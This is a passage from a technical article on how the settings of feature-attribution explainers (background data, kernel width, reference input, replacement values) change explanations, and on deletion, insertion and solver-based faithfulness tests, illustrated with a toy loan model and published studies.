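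Background data is harder to classify. If the goal is to compare with everyone in the training data, a random sample of rows is only an approximation, and its size is a numerical setting. SHAP's documentation suggests that 100 rows are adequate. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size, from 100 rows to 1,000, and explained the predictions for 13,476 admissions each time.

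The variance of the SHAP scores fell steeply as the background dataset grew. For age, the variance summed over all admissions fell from 153 with 100 background rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The ranking of the features stabilized more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and measured how often two rankings had the same features next to each other in the same order. This score rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means identical order. It was lowest for features in the middle of the ranking, so SHAP was more reliable about which features matter most and least. These rankings covered all admissions together, and a single patient's ranking may well be less stable. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many background rows as computing time allows, since that time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

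Hwang and colleagues examined explanations of individual cases, using 100 background rows and five random draws. When they explained a neural network's predictions on Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset of borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The dataset has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 sets covered every possible set, and the variation probably came from the background rows. The leading feature was much more stable on two small datasets, where it kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

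This does not necessarily contradict Patel, who found that KernelSHAP's top three features barely changed between runs. Patel used a different model and different data, and seems to have kept the same 40 background rows in every run, so that only the choice of feature sets varied. An auditor who reruns KernelSHAP with a new seed but the same background rows may therefore miss most of the instability.

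Ten reruns are a sensible starting point. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability scores for LIME and SHAP barely depended on the number of runs, although five runs gave an overly favorable result on one dataset.

### Scope settings change how local the question is

With only four features, LIME can run the loan model on all 16 combinations, so its seed no longer matters. Take D², the squared distance from the applicant, to be the number of features switched off, and let LIME use every feature. The kernel width alone then produces these explanations:

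| Kernel width σ | Job | Guarantor | Payment record | Phone line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 |
| very wide | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to copies that differ from the applicant in one feature, so the result is close to occlusion. A very wide kernel weights all 16 copies equally and reproduces the Shapley values. The payment record drops from first place to third when the width σ passes about 1.2. Every row is correct for its own width, and more computation would not make the rows agree. The auditor can report attributions of 0.2 for the payment record and zero for the phone line without mentioning the width, but any claim about the job has to mention it.

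The default width in the LIME library is ¾√n for n features, measured in standard deviations of the data. For 13 features this is 2.7, which is wide enough to include people very unlike the one being explained. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, say that this default "cannot be regarded as truly local". They measured how far LIME's linear formula strayed from the model's probabilities within the neighbourhood defined by each width. For a simple classifier of wines with 13 features, the typical error was 0.009 at a width of 0.1, 0.26 at a width of 1, and 0.65 at the default. An error of 0.65 is very large for a probability, so the formula's coefficients describe very little of the model's behaviour. A user who wants a broad explanation should check this error before reading the list of attributions.

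A very small width is not automatically better. It needs more samples, and it may answer a narrower question than the user asked. Stadler and colleagues add that the right width can vary from one part of the data to another, because a model may be nearly straight in one region and sharply curved in the next. (OptiLIME, a later method from some of the researchers behind the stability indices, searches for a width automatically.)

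Occlusion explanations depend on patch size, much as LIME explanations depend on kernel width. Bansal and colleagues placed a picture of a tennis ball, 84 pixels wide, on a black background. Square patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank heat maps, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the classifier. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. The blank maps correctly show that no small patch is indispensable on its own, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from them that the classifier ignores the ball. Across the 1,735 photographs, the occlusion heat maps changed more with patch size than SmoothGrad's did with the number of copies.

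### The reference input changes the comparison

The Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) compare the loan applicant with a person who has none of the four features. If the reference is instead an applicant with only a salaried job, who scores 0.7, the Shapley values become (0, 0, 0.2, 0). "Removing" the job now replaces it with the reference's job, so max(x1, x2) is always 1 and neither the job nor the guarantor adds anything.

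The new list divides among the features the 0.2 gap between this applicant and another whom the lender would also approve, so it cannot explain why this applicant got the loan. It is still the right list for a lender who wants to know what separates two successful applicants. Its numbers equal the occlusion scores from the all-zero reference, so two explanations can give the same numbers while making different comparisons.

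The same issue affects k-means clustering, a common remedy for unstable SHAP values. It replaces a large background dataset with a handful of typical rows, and Hwang and colleagues confirm that this greatly reduces the variation between runs. But the explanations were often far from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the random benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for a random sample of 100 rows. Hwang and colleagues note that the clustered background defines a different target, so the gap isn't necessarily an error. Still, an auditor who meant to compare the borrower with the actual population would be better off with the noisier explanation from a random sample.

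### Whether the changes affect accuracy scores

Two heat maps can differ in detail and be equally good, so Bansal and colleagues evaluated every map in three ways. One measure, a test of plausibility, was how well the map located the object in the photograph. The other two came from deletion and insertion curves, which track the model's score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed from the image or added back.

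All three scores varied with the settings, and localisation varied most. For the standard networks, the standard deviation of an image's localisation score was on average about half its mean. Changing the occlusion square by a single pixel left the heat maps looking almost identical but changed the localisation scores by about 10%. Across the tested settings and scores, the explanations of the robust networks varied less than half as much as those of the standard ones, so some of an explainer's apparent instability evidently comes from the model.

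Bansal and colleagues found that the insertion score varied 130.5 times as much with the number of patches into which LIME cut the image as with LIME's seed. They averaged the score over all 1,735 images before measuring the variation. A new seed raises the score for some images and lowers it for others, so these changes largely cancel out in the average, while a new patch count can shift the scores of all the images in the same direction. The ratio therefore describes the effect on a benchmark result. The seed may matter far more to the explanation for one patient or one loan applicant, and Bansal and colleagues warn that averages conceal the sensitivity of individual explanations.

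### The choice of explainer is one more setting

An auditor can also hold everything else fixed and change the explainer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. They judged disagreement by the top features and those features' order and signs. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are different quantities.

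Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same direction. They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular, text and image data. They used enough samples for the explainers to converge, or far more than earlier work recommended, so seed noise can't explain much of what they found.

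For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of explainers had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement on tabular data is easy to overrate because lists drawn from a few features overlap by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on a dataset of criminal defendants that has only seven, and two random top-five lists from seven features share 71% of their entries on average.

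Much of the disagreement is between explainers that measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but pairs that crossed these groups disagreed. The likely reason is that the first two methods measure how fast the output changes at the case, whereas the other two measure how much each input contributed relative to a reference. Before counting a disagreement against either explainer, an auditor should give both the same reference input and, where possible, the same scope. If they still disagree, both may be correct, as with occlusion and the Shapley values on the loan model.

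In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Choosing the explanation that most explainers agree on would be no safer, because several explainers can share a reference input or a flaw.

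### Small changes to the input

A related test keeps the settings fixed and changes the input slightly, on the assumption that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. This assumption fails if the small change also alters the model's prediction. An explanation of "dog" should differ from an explanation of "cat", so comparing them measures the model's fragility.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore discarded every pair in which the most probable label changed, and reported how many pairs remained. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images. In the worst conditions, the label changed in 99% or more of the pairs, so the stability scores would have been almost meaningless without the filter. The figure is that high partly because they did not fit the networks to two of their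 three datasets, but the argument for the filter doesn't depend on how high it is.

An input that keeps the same label after a change may still need a different explanation. If a change to the loan application lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.55, the lender still approves it, but the explanation should change. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting the change in confidence as a stricter filter, though they didn't apply such a limit. When an image is rotated, a heat map that correctly follows the object no longer lines up with the original heat map, so the tester should rotate the new map back before comparing them.

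Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the last layers of an image network, was the most stable of the four explainers Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared. On ImageNet photographs, its rank correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.60 for Integrated Gradients and 0.58 for LIME. They attribute Grad-CAM's stability to its coarse map of 7 by 7 cells, which smooths over small changes. Even so, the Jaccard overlap of its 100 highest-scoring points was only 0.31.

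### A stable explanation can be wrong

An explainer can give the same explanation under every setting and still be wrong. One that returns (0, 0, 0, 1) for every loan applicant always ranks the phone line first, although the lender's formula doesn't contain it. Changing the seed, the kernel width, the reference input or small details of the application has no effect, so the explainer's VSI is 100 and its top-k overlap is complete. Visani and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measures, as do Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar of theirs.

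The problem also arises with real explainers. Bansal and colleagues found that smoothing over more noisy copies made SmoothGrad's maps for the standard ResNet up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps, even though the two networks behave differently.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, measured the stability and faithfulness of explanations for models trained on 32 tabular datasets. They measured stability by changing each case slightly 20 times and recording how far the explanation moved. For faithfulness, they altered the features and measured how well the attribution scores tracked the changes in the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. LIME was generally the most stable explainer, but its faithfulness was the least consistent. In one group of fairly accurate models,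 its explanations moved by an average of 0.24, compared with 1.25 for KernelSHAP, but its average faithfulness was −0.08, compared with 0.37. An auditor who looked only at stability would have chosen LIME. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME's kernel width, which they had set to 0.1, was responsible for these results.

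## Change the top-ranked features and see whether the prediction changes

An explainer that always ranks the phone line first passes every stability test, because those tests compare explanations with each other, not with the model. To catch it, an auditor has to remove the features it ranks highest and run the model again. The loan applicant still scores 0.9 without the phone line, but also scores 0.9 without the job, which ranks first in a correct Shapley list. Removing a single feature therefore doesn't distinguish the sound explanation from the worthless one.

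### The test for one prediction

A more useful version of the test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the case and note the score and the decision. If there are several classes, keep following the score of the class the model first predicted, as Shanklin and colleagues do, even if another class overtakes it.
2. Replace the top k features, run the model again, and note how far the score falls and whether the decision flips.
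3. Do the same with k random features, many times over, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the k lowest-ranked features.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several values of k.

The loan model is small enough that we can try every group of features instead of a sample. The table shows how far the score falls for three explanations when features are replaced with zero. If features tie, the lower-numbered one goes first. A fall of more than 0.4 takes the applicant below the lender's cut-off.

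| Features removed | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, average | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Top k by Shapley value | 0 | 0.6, declined | 0.8, declined |
| Lowest k by Shapley value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Top k by occlusion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8, declined |
| Lowest k by occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.6, declined |
| Top k, phone line first | 0 | 0 | 0.6, declined |
| Lowest k, phone line first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8, declined |

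A fall in score shows little without the controls. Removing the top three features of the phone-line list lowers the score by 0.6 and flips the decision, but removing three random features lowers it by 0.45 on average, and removing the three lowest-ranked features lowers it by 0.8.

Testing the lowest-ranked features also exposes a fault in the occlusion list that testing the top features misses. Occlusion gives the job, the guarantor and the phone line a score of zero, but removing all three together changes the prediction from approving the loan to rejecting it.

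Removing features can make an input unrealistic, and the model may react to that alone. Random removals also show roughly how large this reaction is.

Success on one case is weak evidence even with controls, so the auditor needs to pool many cases. Of the six pairs, only the Shapley pair flips the decision, so a random list had a one-in-six chance of doing as well.

Negative attribution scores complicate the choice of "lowest-ranked" features. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a feature with a negative score can be highly informative, for instance because it supports a rival class more strongly. Removing it may well raise the model's score for the class being explained. To check that some features don't matter, the auditor should therefore remove those with attribution scores nearest zero. The auditor should test the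 most negative features separately, expecting the class score to rise when they are removed.

### When a correct attribution fails

The guarantor can substitute for the job, so the score falls to 0.3 only when the applicant loses both. Zhou and colleagues criticize tests that remove features one after another because, when either of two inputs is enough, these tests count the first one removed as useless.

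Features that only work together cause the opposite problem. Suppose the lender wanted both a job and a guarantor, and the score was 0.1 + 0.8·min(x1, x2). The job and the guarantor would each have a Shapley value of 0.4. Removing the job would lower the score by 0.8, and then removing the guarantor would not change it. The job would therefore look twice as important as its Shapley value implies, and the guarantor would look irrelevant.

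Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, measure such interactions with differences of differences. For two features i and j:

interaction = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

For the job and the guarantor, this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6. A negative value means that removing both features lowers the prediction by more than the two separate falls combined, so the features are substitutes. A positive value, such as the 0.8 for the lender who wants both, means that the features depend on each other. If the value is zero, the fall from removing both equals the sum of the separate falls.

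An auditor can compute this for every pair of features in a small table of data. With 20 features, that takes 190 runs on top of the 20 single removals. Testing pairs would miss a set of three substitutes, because removing any two would leave the third in place. But someone who knows that a lender accepts a job, a guarantor or a large deposit as security can remove all three as a group. Photographs have far too many pixels to test every pair, so testers usually remove blocks of neighbouring pixels instead.

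The other remedy is to try several values of k. Zhou and colleagues note that a small k may miss important features and a large one may include unnecessary ones. A very large k also makes the test uninformative, because every list gives the same result once all the features are removed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Instead of picking a few values of k, the tester can remove the features one at a time, in order of attribution, and plot the score after each removal. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarised this plot with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

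AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without the top k) ]

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, the number of removals, and the result is averaged over many images. A good ranking makes the score drop early, which gives a large AOPC. The tester chooses L, and that choice can change which ranking gets the larger AOPC. On the loan model, the AOPC after one removal is 0.1 for occlusion and 0 for the Shapley order, but after two removals it is 0.13 for occlusion and 0.2 for the Shapley order.

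Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They replaced 9-by-9-pixel blocks with random values, stopping after 100 blocks (about 16% of the image), and repeated the process ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explainer that passes the output score backwards through the network, had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Some of the same researchers had proposed that method.

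The more useful result for an auditor is that maps based on the size of the gradient beat a random order on one image collection, at least over the first removals, but did worse than random on another with the same classifier. Samek and colleagues suggest that the photographs in the second collection were too unlike the training images for the classifier's gradients to be informative. Testing on only the first collection would not have revealed this problem.

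In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) continued the removals until nothing was left and measured the area under the curve, which they called the deletion metric. A smaller area is better. Their insertion metric starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of attribution, so a larger area is better. The horizontal axis is the fraction of features removed or restored. Hama and colleagues show an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27. The classifier would get this area if it stayed certain until 27% of the pixels had been removed and then lost all confidence at once. A gradual decline can give the same area, so the plot is worth keeping too.

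On the loan model, deleting features in Shapley order takes the score from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The average heights of the four segments are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the area is 0.45. The same calculation for other orders gives:

| Order | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley: job, guarantor, record, phone | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion: record, job, guarantor, phone | 0.50 | 0.65 |
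| Job, record, guarantor, phone | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Phone, job, guarantor, record | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The Shapley order scores better than the occlusion order on both curves, and occlusion scores better than chance. But the margins are small for a single case. Six of the 24 possible orders have a deletion area of 0.50 or less, so a random order would match or beat occlusion a quarter of the time.

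### Why the best order depends on the curve

No single ordering of the loan model's features is best on both the deletion and insertion curves. Removing the job and the guarantor first gives a better deletion curve, because the score stays high until both are gone. For insertion, it is better to restore one of them early and then the payment record, because restoring the other adds nothing.

The Shapley order therefore isn't the best possible for insertion, even though the Shapley values are exact. Hama and colleagues construct a three-feature example in which an interaction between two of the features also makes the Shapley order suboptimal. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many sets of other features, whereas the curve uses only the effect at the feature's place in the order. They also show that the Shapley order is optimal if the model is a sum of separate feature effects,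 or an increasing function of such a sum, as logistic regression is.

Interactions also change the average deletion area of a random order. Hama and colleagues prove that random orders average out to a straight line only when interactions are absent. In the loan model, the straight line from 0.9 down to 0.1 has an area of 0.50, but random orders average 0.625 because they often remove one substitute long before the other. The occlusion order would look worthless if the auditor compared it with the line, so the auditor should run random orders instead. The auditor could also subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, since the difference averages exactly zero over random orders whatever the interactions. This difference is 0.25 for the Shapley order, 0.15 for occlusion and −0.15 for the list that starts with the phone line.

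With photographs, the sharpness of the heat map also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) compared maps on coarser and finer grids for 1,000 images, and found that sharper maps did better on deletion while more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps test the model close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. This argument is reasonable, but the paper's own explainer also does best on deletion. An auditor can avoid choosing between the two tests by reporting both areas.

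A very good area does not prove that an explanation is good either. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang, who showed that one can search directly for the order of removals that changes the prediction most. This order gets a very good result on the test, but it is chosen to disrupt the model efficiently, so we may learn little from it about how the model reached its prediction.

The curves also work for regression. Hama and colleagues used them on a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore, where neither end of the curve is near zero. They compared each of 391 houses with another real house that differed from it in at least 12 features, and measured the area between the curve and the straight line. KernelSHAP ranked the features best overall, but Integrated Gradients came close and was much faster.

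### Thirty sales forecasts

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, reports how much better than random an attribution did. The model is a neural network that predicts grocery sales for 174,685 shop-product combinations from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. Kechyn drew 30 of these combinations at random. The deletion test measured how far the forecast moved, in either direction, as inputs were removed, and the insertion test measured how quickly it returned to the original as they were restored.

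The average gap between the attribution order and a random order was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003). The p-value is the probability of an average gap at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. Kechyn repeated the evaluation with five random seeds for the background data. The deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 and the insertion gap between 0.269 and 0.284, and all ten results were statistically significant. Repeating a removal test in this way is a good check on the explainer's settings.

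The results vary widely around these averages, as Kechyn acknowledges. The standard deviation across series was 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the attribution did worse than a random order for nearly one series in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion. A shop manager with one forecast to explain therefore can't assume that its explanation is a good one.

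It is also unclear which explainer passed the test. Kechyn's paper proposes a method that reveals groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or the promotions, and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. But the curves need a score for each input, and the five seeds control the background data for SHAP. The test therefore seems to support the ranking from SHAP, which Kechyn kept for other parts of the analysis, more than it supports the proposed method.

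### Normalised scores and correlations

Confident predictions can dominate an average over many cases, because an applicant's score can fall further from 0.9 than from 0.55. Cai and colleagues mention versions of the AOPC that normalise the result to reduce this effect. A simple method is to divide each fall by the gap between the scores of the case and the reference input. For the loan applicant the gap is 0.8, and removing the Shapley pair accounts for 75% of it. This method is unreliable when the two scores are nearly equal, because dividing by a small gap inflates tiny differences.

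Another option is to rescale each area so that the random average is 0% and the best possible order is 100%. On deletion, the Shapley order scores 100% and the occlusion order scores 71%. Finding the best order requires trying every order, which is only practical with a handful of features.

Other tests compare the attribution scores with changes in the prediction, without using the curve. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) used a benchmark with two such tests. The faithfulness test removes each feature alone and computes the Pearson correlation between the attribution scores and the resulting falls in the prediction. The monotonicity test sorts the features by attribution and counts how often the fall shrinks from one feature to the next.

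These tests use every score, including those in the middle of the list, but they miss redundancy when features are removed one at a time. In the loan model, the fall in the prediction when one feature is removed is that feature's occlusion score, so occlusion gets a correlation of 1 and the Shapley values get 0. When features are removed in pairs, the Shapley values score higher than occlusion, as the earlier comparison over pairs showed. A published correlation is hard to interpret if you don't know how many features the tester removed at a time.

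### Counting the direction of the change

Removal tests assume that taking away an important feature lowers the score. This suits explainers that compare the case with a reference, but it can wrongly penalize a plain gradient. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for each year in a job. An applicant has been employed for 1 year, and the reference value is the average, 5 years. The gradient for this feature is +2. "Removing" the feature changes 1 to 5 and raises the score by 8 points, so the test marks the gradient as wrong even though it is correct. Integrated Gradients gives the feature (1 − 5) × 2 = −8, ranks it near the bottom, and passes.

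Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for this by adding two signs. If step t changes feature i, then

DPCₜ = sign(attribution of i) × sign(change in i) × (score after the step − score before it)

In the example, all three factors are positive, and so is the result. The result is positive whenever the score moves in the direction the gradient implies. Iselborn and colleagues run the removals twice, once from the top of the list and once from the bottom, and combine the steps into one number that weights the early steps more heavily.

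The experiments covered seven explainers on credit records and images of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. They compared 4,744 combinations of explainer and settings, which the abstract calls "explanations". A linear model's gradient did barely better than random scores on the ordinary test, even though it describes the model exactly. On the directed version, it did much better than the other explainers.

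The correction doesn't make the directed test better for every purpose. On the linear credit model, it often rated a version of SHAP worse than random scores, because SHAP compares against a reference while the directed test checks for local slopes. Iselborn and colleagues recommend computing both numbers, which requires no extra model runs.

Iselborn and colleagues also present the directed test as a substitute for infidelity with small random changes that takes less compute. It needed 40 runs of the model per explanation instead of 640, was about ten times as fast, and gives the same answer each time. Across the explainers other than LIME, the two measures agreed moderately, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 in absolute value. For LIME on one of the neural networks, they disagreed strongly. The researchers attribute this to faults in infidelity, including a very narrow range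 of scores, but it could also mean that the two tests measure different things on that model. The researchers also say their test is less accurate on images, where one step changes many pixels in conflicting directions.

### Counting flipped decisions

People who use a model to approve or refuse applications often care more about the decision than the score. The Impact-Score therefore measures the share of cases in which removing the reported features either flips the decision or at least halves the score. On the loan application, the Shapley pair counts as a success and the occlusion pair as a failure.

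The second condition, that the probability halves, adds almost nothing for a model with two classes and a cut-off of 0.5. The winning class starts with a probability between 0.5 and 1, so halving it brings it to 0.5 or below, which flips the decision anyway. The condition matters when there are more classes or a different cut-off.

Geada and colleagues applied the measure to a neural network trained on about 10,000 home-equity credit records with 23 features. They removed the top k features, for k from 1 to 10, and averaged ten runs. Their own version of LIME had a higher Impact-Score than two configurations of the standard version at every k. The comparison helps in choosing among the three, but it lacks a control that removes randomly chosen features. Removing any ten of the 23 features might flip many decisions, and Geada and colleagues stop near half the features because they wouldn't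 expect reliable predictions beyond that point.

A count of flips also depends on how many cases are close to the cut-off. Removing almost any feature can flip an application that scores 0.51, while one that scores 0.95 may keep the same prediction even without its most important feature. An auditor should compare explainers on the same cases and report the average fall in score alongside the number of flips.

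### Exact checks with a solver

Each of these tests tries only some of the possible changes. For some models, a computer can cover every possible input at once. With the loan applicant's job fixed and the other three features free to take any values, the score can't fall below 0.7, so the job alone guarantees approval. With only the clean payment record fixed, the score can fall to 0.3, so the payment record alone doesn't guarantee approval, although removing one feature at a time gave the opposite impression.

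Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested explanations of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translated every path through every tree into a constraint that if an input follows the path, the tree adds a particular number. They then gave the constraints to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist. The solver looked for an input that had the same values for the reported features as the original case but received a different prediction.

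One example is a model that sorts animals into classes. Anchor, an explainer that produces if-then rules, explained the model's prediction for a pit viper with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits that rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. To repair the rule, the program starts with all the viper's features and drops each one that isn't needed to guarantee the prediction, trying the features outside the original rule first. The repaired rule requires a backbone and a tail, and no legs, feathers, milk or fins. The model classifies every possible input that fits this rule as a reptile.

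Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the check for every distinct record in five datasets:

| Dataset | LIME: features not sufficient | Anchor: features not sufficient | LIME: sufficient, none to spare | Anchor: sufficient, none to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
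| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The remaining explanations were sufficient but contained at least one unnecessary feature. Part of the problem is that some explanations are too short. On the German credit data, Anchor's rules used 2.2 features on average, while the corrected rules used 9.0. Length doesn't explain LIME's failures, because Ignatiev and colleagues set the number of features it reported to the size of an explanation they knew to be sufficient.

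### Whether an exact check asks too much

One objection to this test is that LIME's formula is meant to describe the model only near the case being explained, and a toad is far from a pit viper. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that the failures are not surprising for this reason. The objection is weaker for Anchor. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) quotes the definition given by Anchor's developers, under which changes to the remaining features do not matter. But that definition includes the word "locally", so even Anchor's explanations are not meant to hold for every possible input.

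The check also counts inputs that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism and reports that results were less negative on average in later work that excluded combinations conflicting with patterns in the data. An explanation also fails the check if there is a single counterexample among millions of inputs. Marques-Silva cites another study, which estimated how often the prediction changes when the reported features stay fixed and found that the risk of a change was still significant.

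The objection is a valid defence of LIME's method, but it doesn't help a person who reads the list as the reasons that determined the decision. An auditor can avoid most of the dispute by having the solver test the claim the explanation actually makes. If that claim covers only applicants within five years of this applicant's age and with a similar income, the auditor adds those limits as constraints.

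Marques-Silva goes further and argues that Shapley values themselves are misleading, because they can favour a feature that no minimal sufficient set contains. In one example, the output is 1 if x4 is on together with exactly two of the other three features. With all four on, the output is 0, and changing x4 alone leaves it at 0. But x4 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, against −0.12 for each of the others. These values are correct, and whether they are misleading depends on the question they are used to answer. When the values of the other features are unknown, turning x4 on makes an output of 1 more likely, and the Shapley value includes that effect. The example is a good reason not to read a Shapley ranking as a list of sufficient reasons.

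The checks were fast enough for the boosted trees, averaging between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds. But the solver needs the model's full internal structure, which an outside auditor may not have, and Marques-Silva wrote in 2023 that neural networks were still difficult for such methods. When the solver can't be used, an auditor can fix the reported features, fill in the rest with many different values, and run the model each time. This can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

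## Choose what replaces a removed feature

Any replacement for a removed feature can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Training does little to determine the model's output for such an input, so the score may fall just because the input is unusual, or stay high even though the removed features mattered.

### Two models that treat every real applicant alike

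Suppose every applicant in the lender's training data with a clean payment record also has a job, a guarantor or both. When a tester removes the job and the guarantor from our applicant, the model receives (0, 0, 1, 1), a combination that no applicant in the data has. The lender's formula gives 0.3 for that combination. Suppose an altered model gives 0.8 instead and matches the original everywhere else. Both models give every applicant in the data the same score, so no accuracy check on that data could distinguish them. But the comprehensiveness of the job and the guarantor is 0.6 for the original model and 0.1 for the altered one.

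The comparison between explainers changes too. The top pair by occlusion, the payment record and the job, has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 in both models. This is lower than the score for the job and the guarantor in the original model, but higher than their score in the altered one.

Recomputing the attribution doesn't help. Let the altered model also return 0.8 for the same person without a phone line, (0, 0, 1, 0). The Shapley values, which were (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0), become about (0.217, 0.217, 0.367, 0). The payment record now comes first, and the new top pair, the record and the job, does better on the removal test than the old one. The explainer and the test appear to confirm each other, but they do so because both query the same impossible applicants. (The explainer's own reference input can create such applicants even when nobody runs a removal test.)

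Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that an explanation should not differ between these two models, because neither the explanation of a real case nor its score should depend on how the model behaves away from real data. This rule is sensible for an auditor who wants to know how the lender has treated its applicants. It is less suitable for one who wants to know what the lender would do next year, when someone with a clean record but no job or guarantor may well apply. The altered model would approve that person, while the original would refuse.

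### How the replacement changes the ranking of explainers

Blanking thousands of pixels in a photograph also produces a kind of image the network never saw in training. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They compared more than 15 explainers on the image classifier ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs for the deletion test. Across their experiments they tried 11 replacements, including random noise, a single fixed value, the local average colour, shuffled pixels and versions that kept only some of the image's spatial frequencies.

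The deletion ranking of the explainers changed greatly with the replacement, even though the network and the attributions stayed the same. The rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

The instability appears even in a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Replacing xᵢ with zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, and explainers do best on the deletion test when they rank the features that cause the largest falls first. Picard and colleagues prove that four explainers produce the best possible order in this case: occlusion, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE, which averages the model's scores over randomly masked copies. If the tester adds random noise to a feature instead, the average change in the score depends only on wᵢ. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights,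 are then optimal.

The paper's noise result needs a correction because the noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each input by 0.5 on average. In the model a + 2b with a = 5 and b = 1, setting a to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting b to zero lowers it by 2, so a should be removed first. Adding the noise to a instead raises the score by 0.5 on average, and adding it to b raises it by 1. The gradient ranks b first, which makes the score rise fastest and gives the worst deletion area. If the noise lowered the inputs on average, the gradient would give the best deletion area. The main conclusion still holds, because the replacement determines which explainer ranks first even in a model whose workings are completely known.

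### Why insertion looks more stable

In the linear model, the replacement affects insertion as much as deletion, but on ResNet-50 the insertion ranking changed much less than the deletion ranking. Picard and colleagues' explanation for this difference is a reason against preferring insertion.

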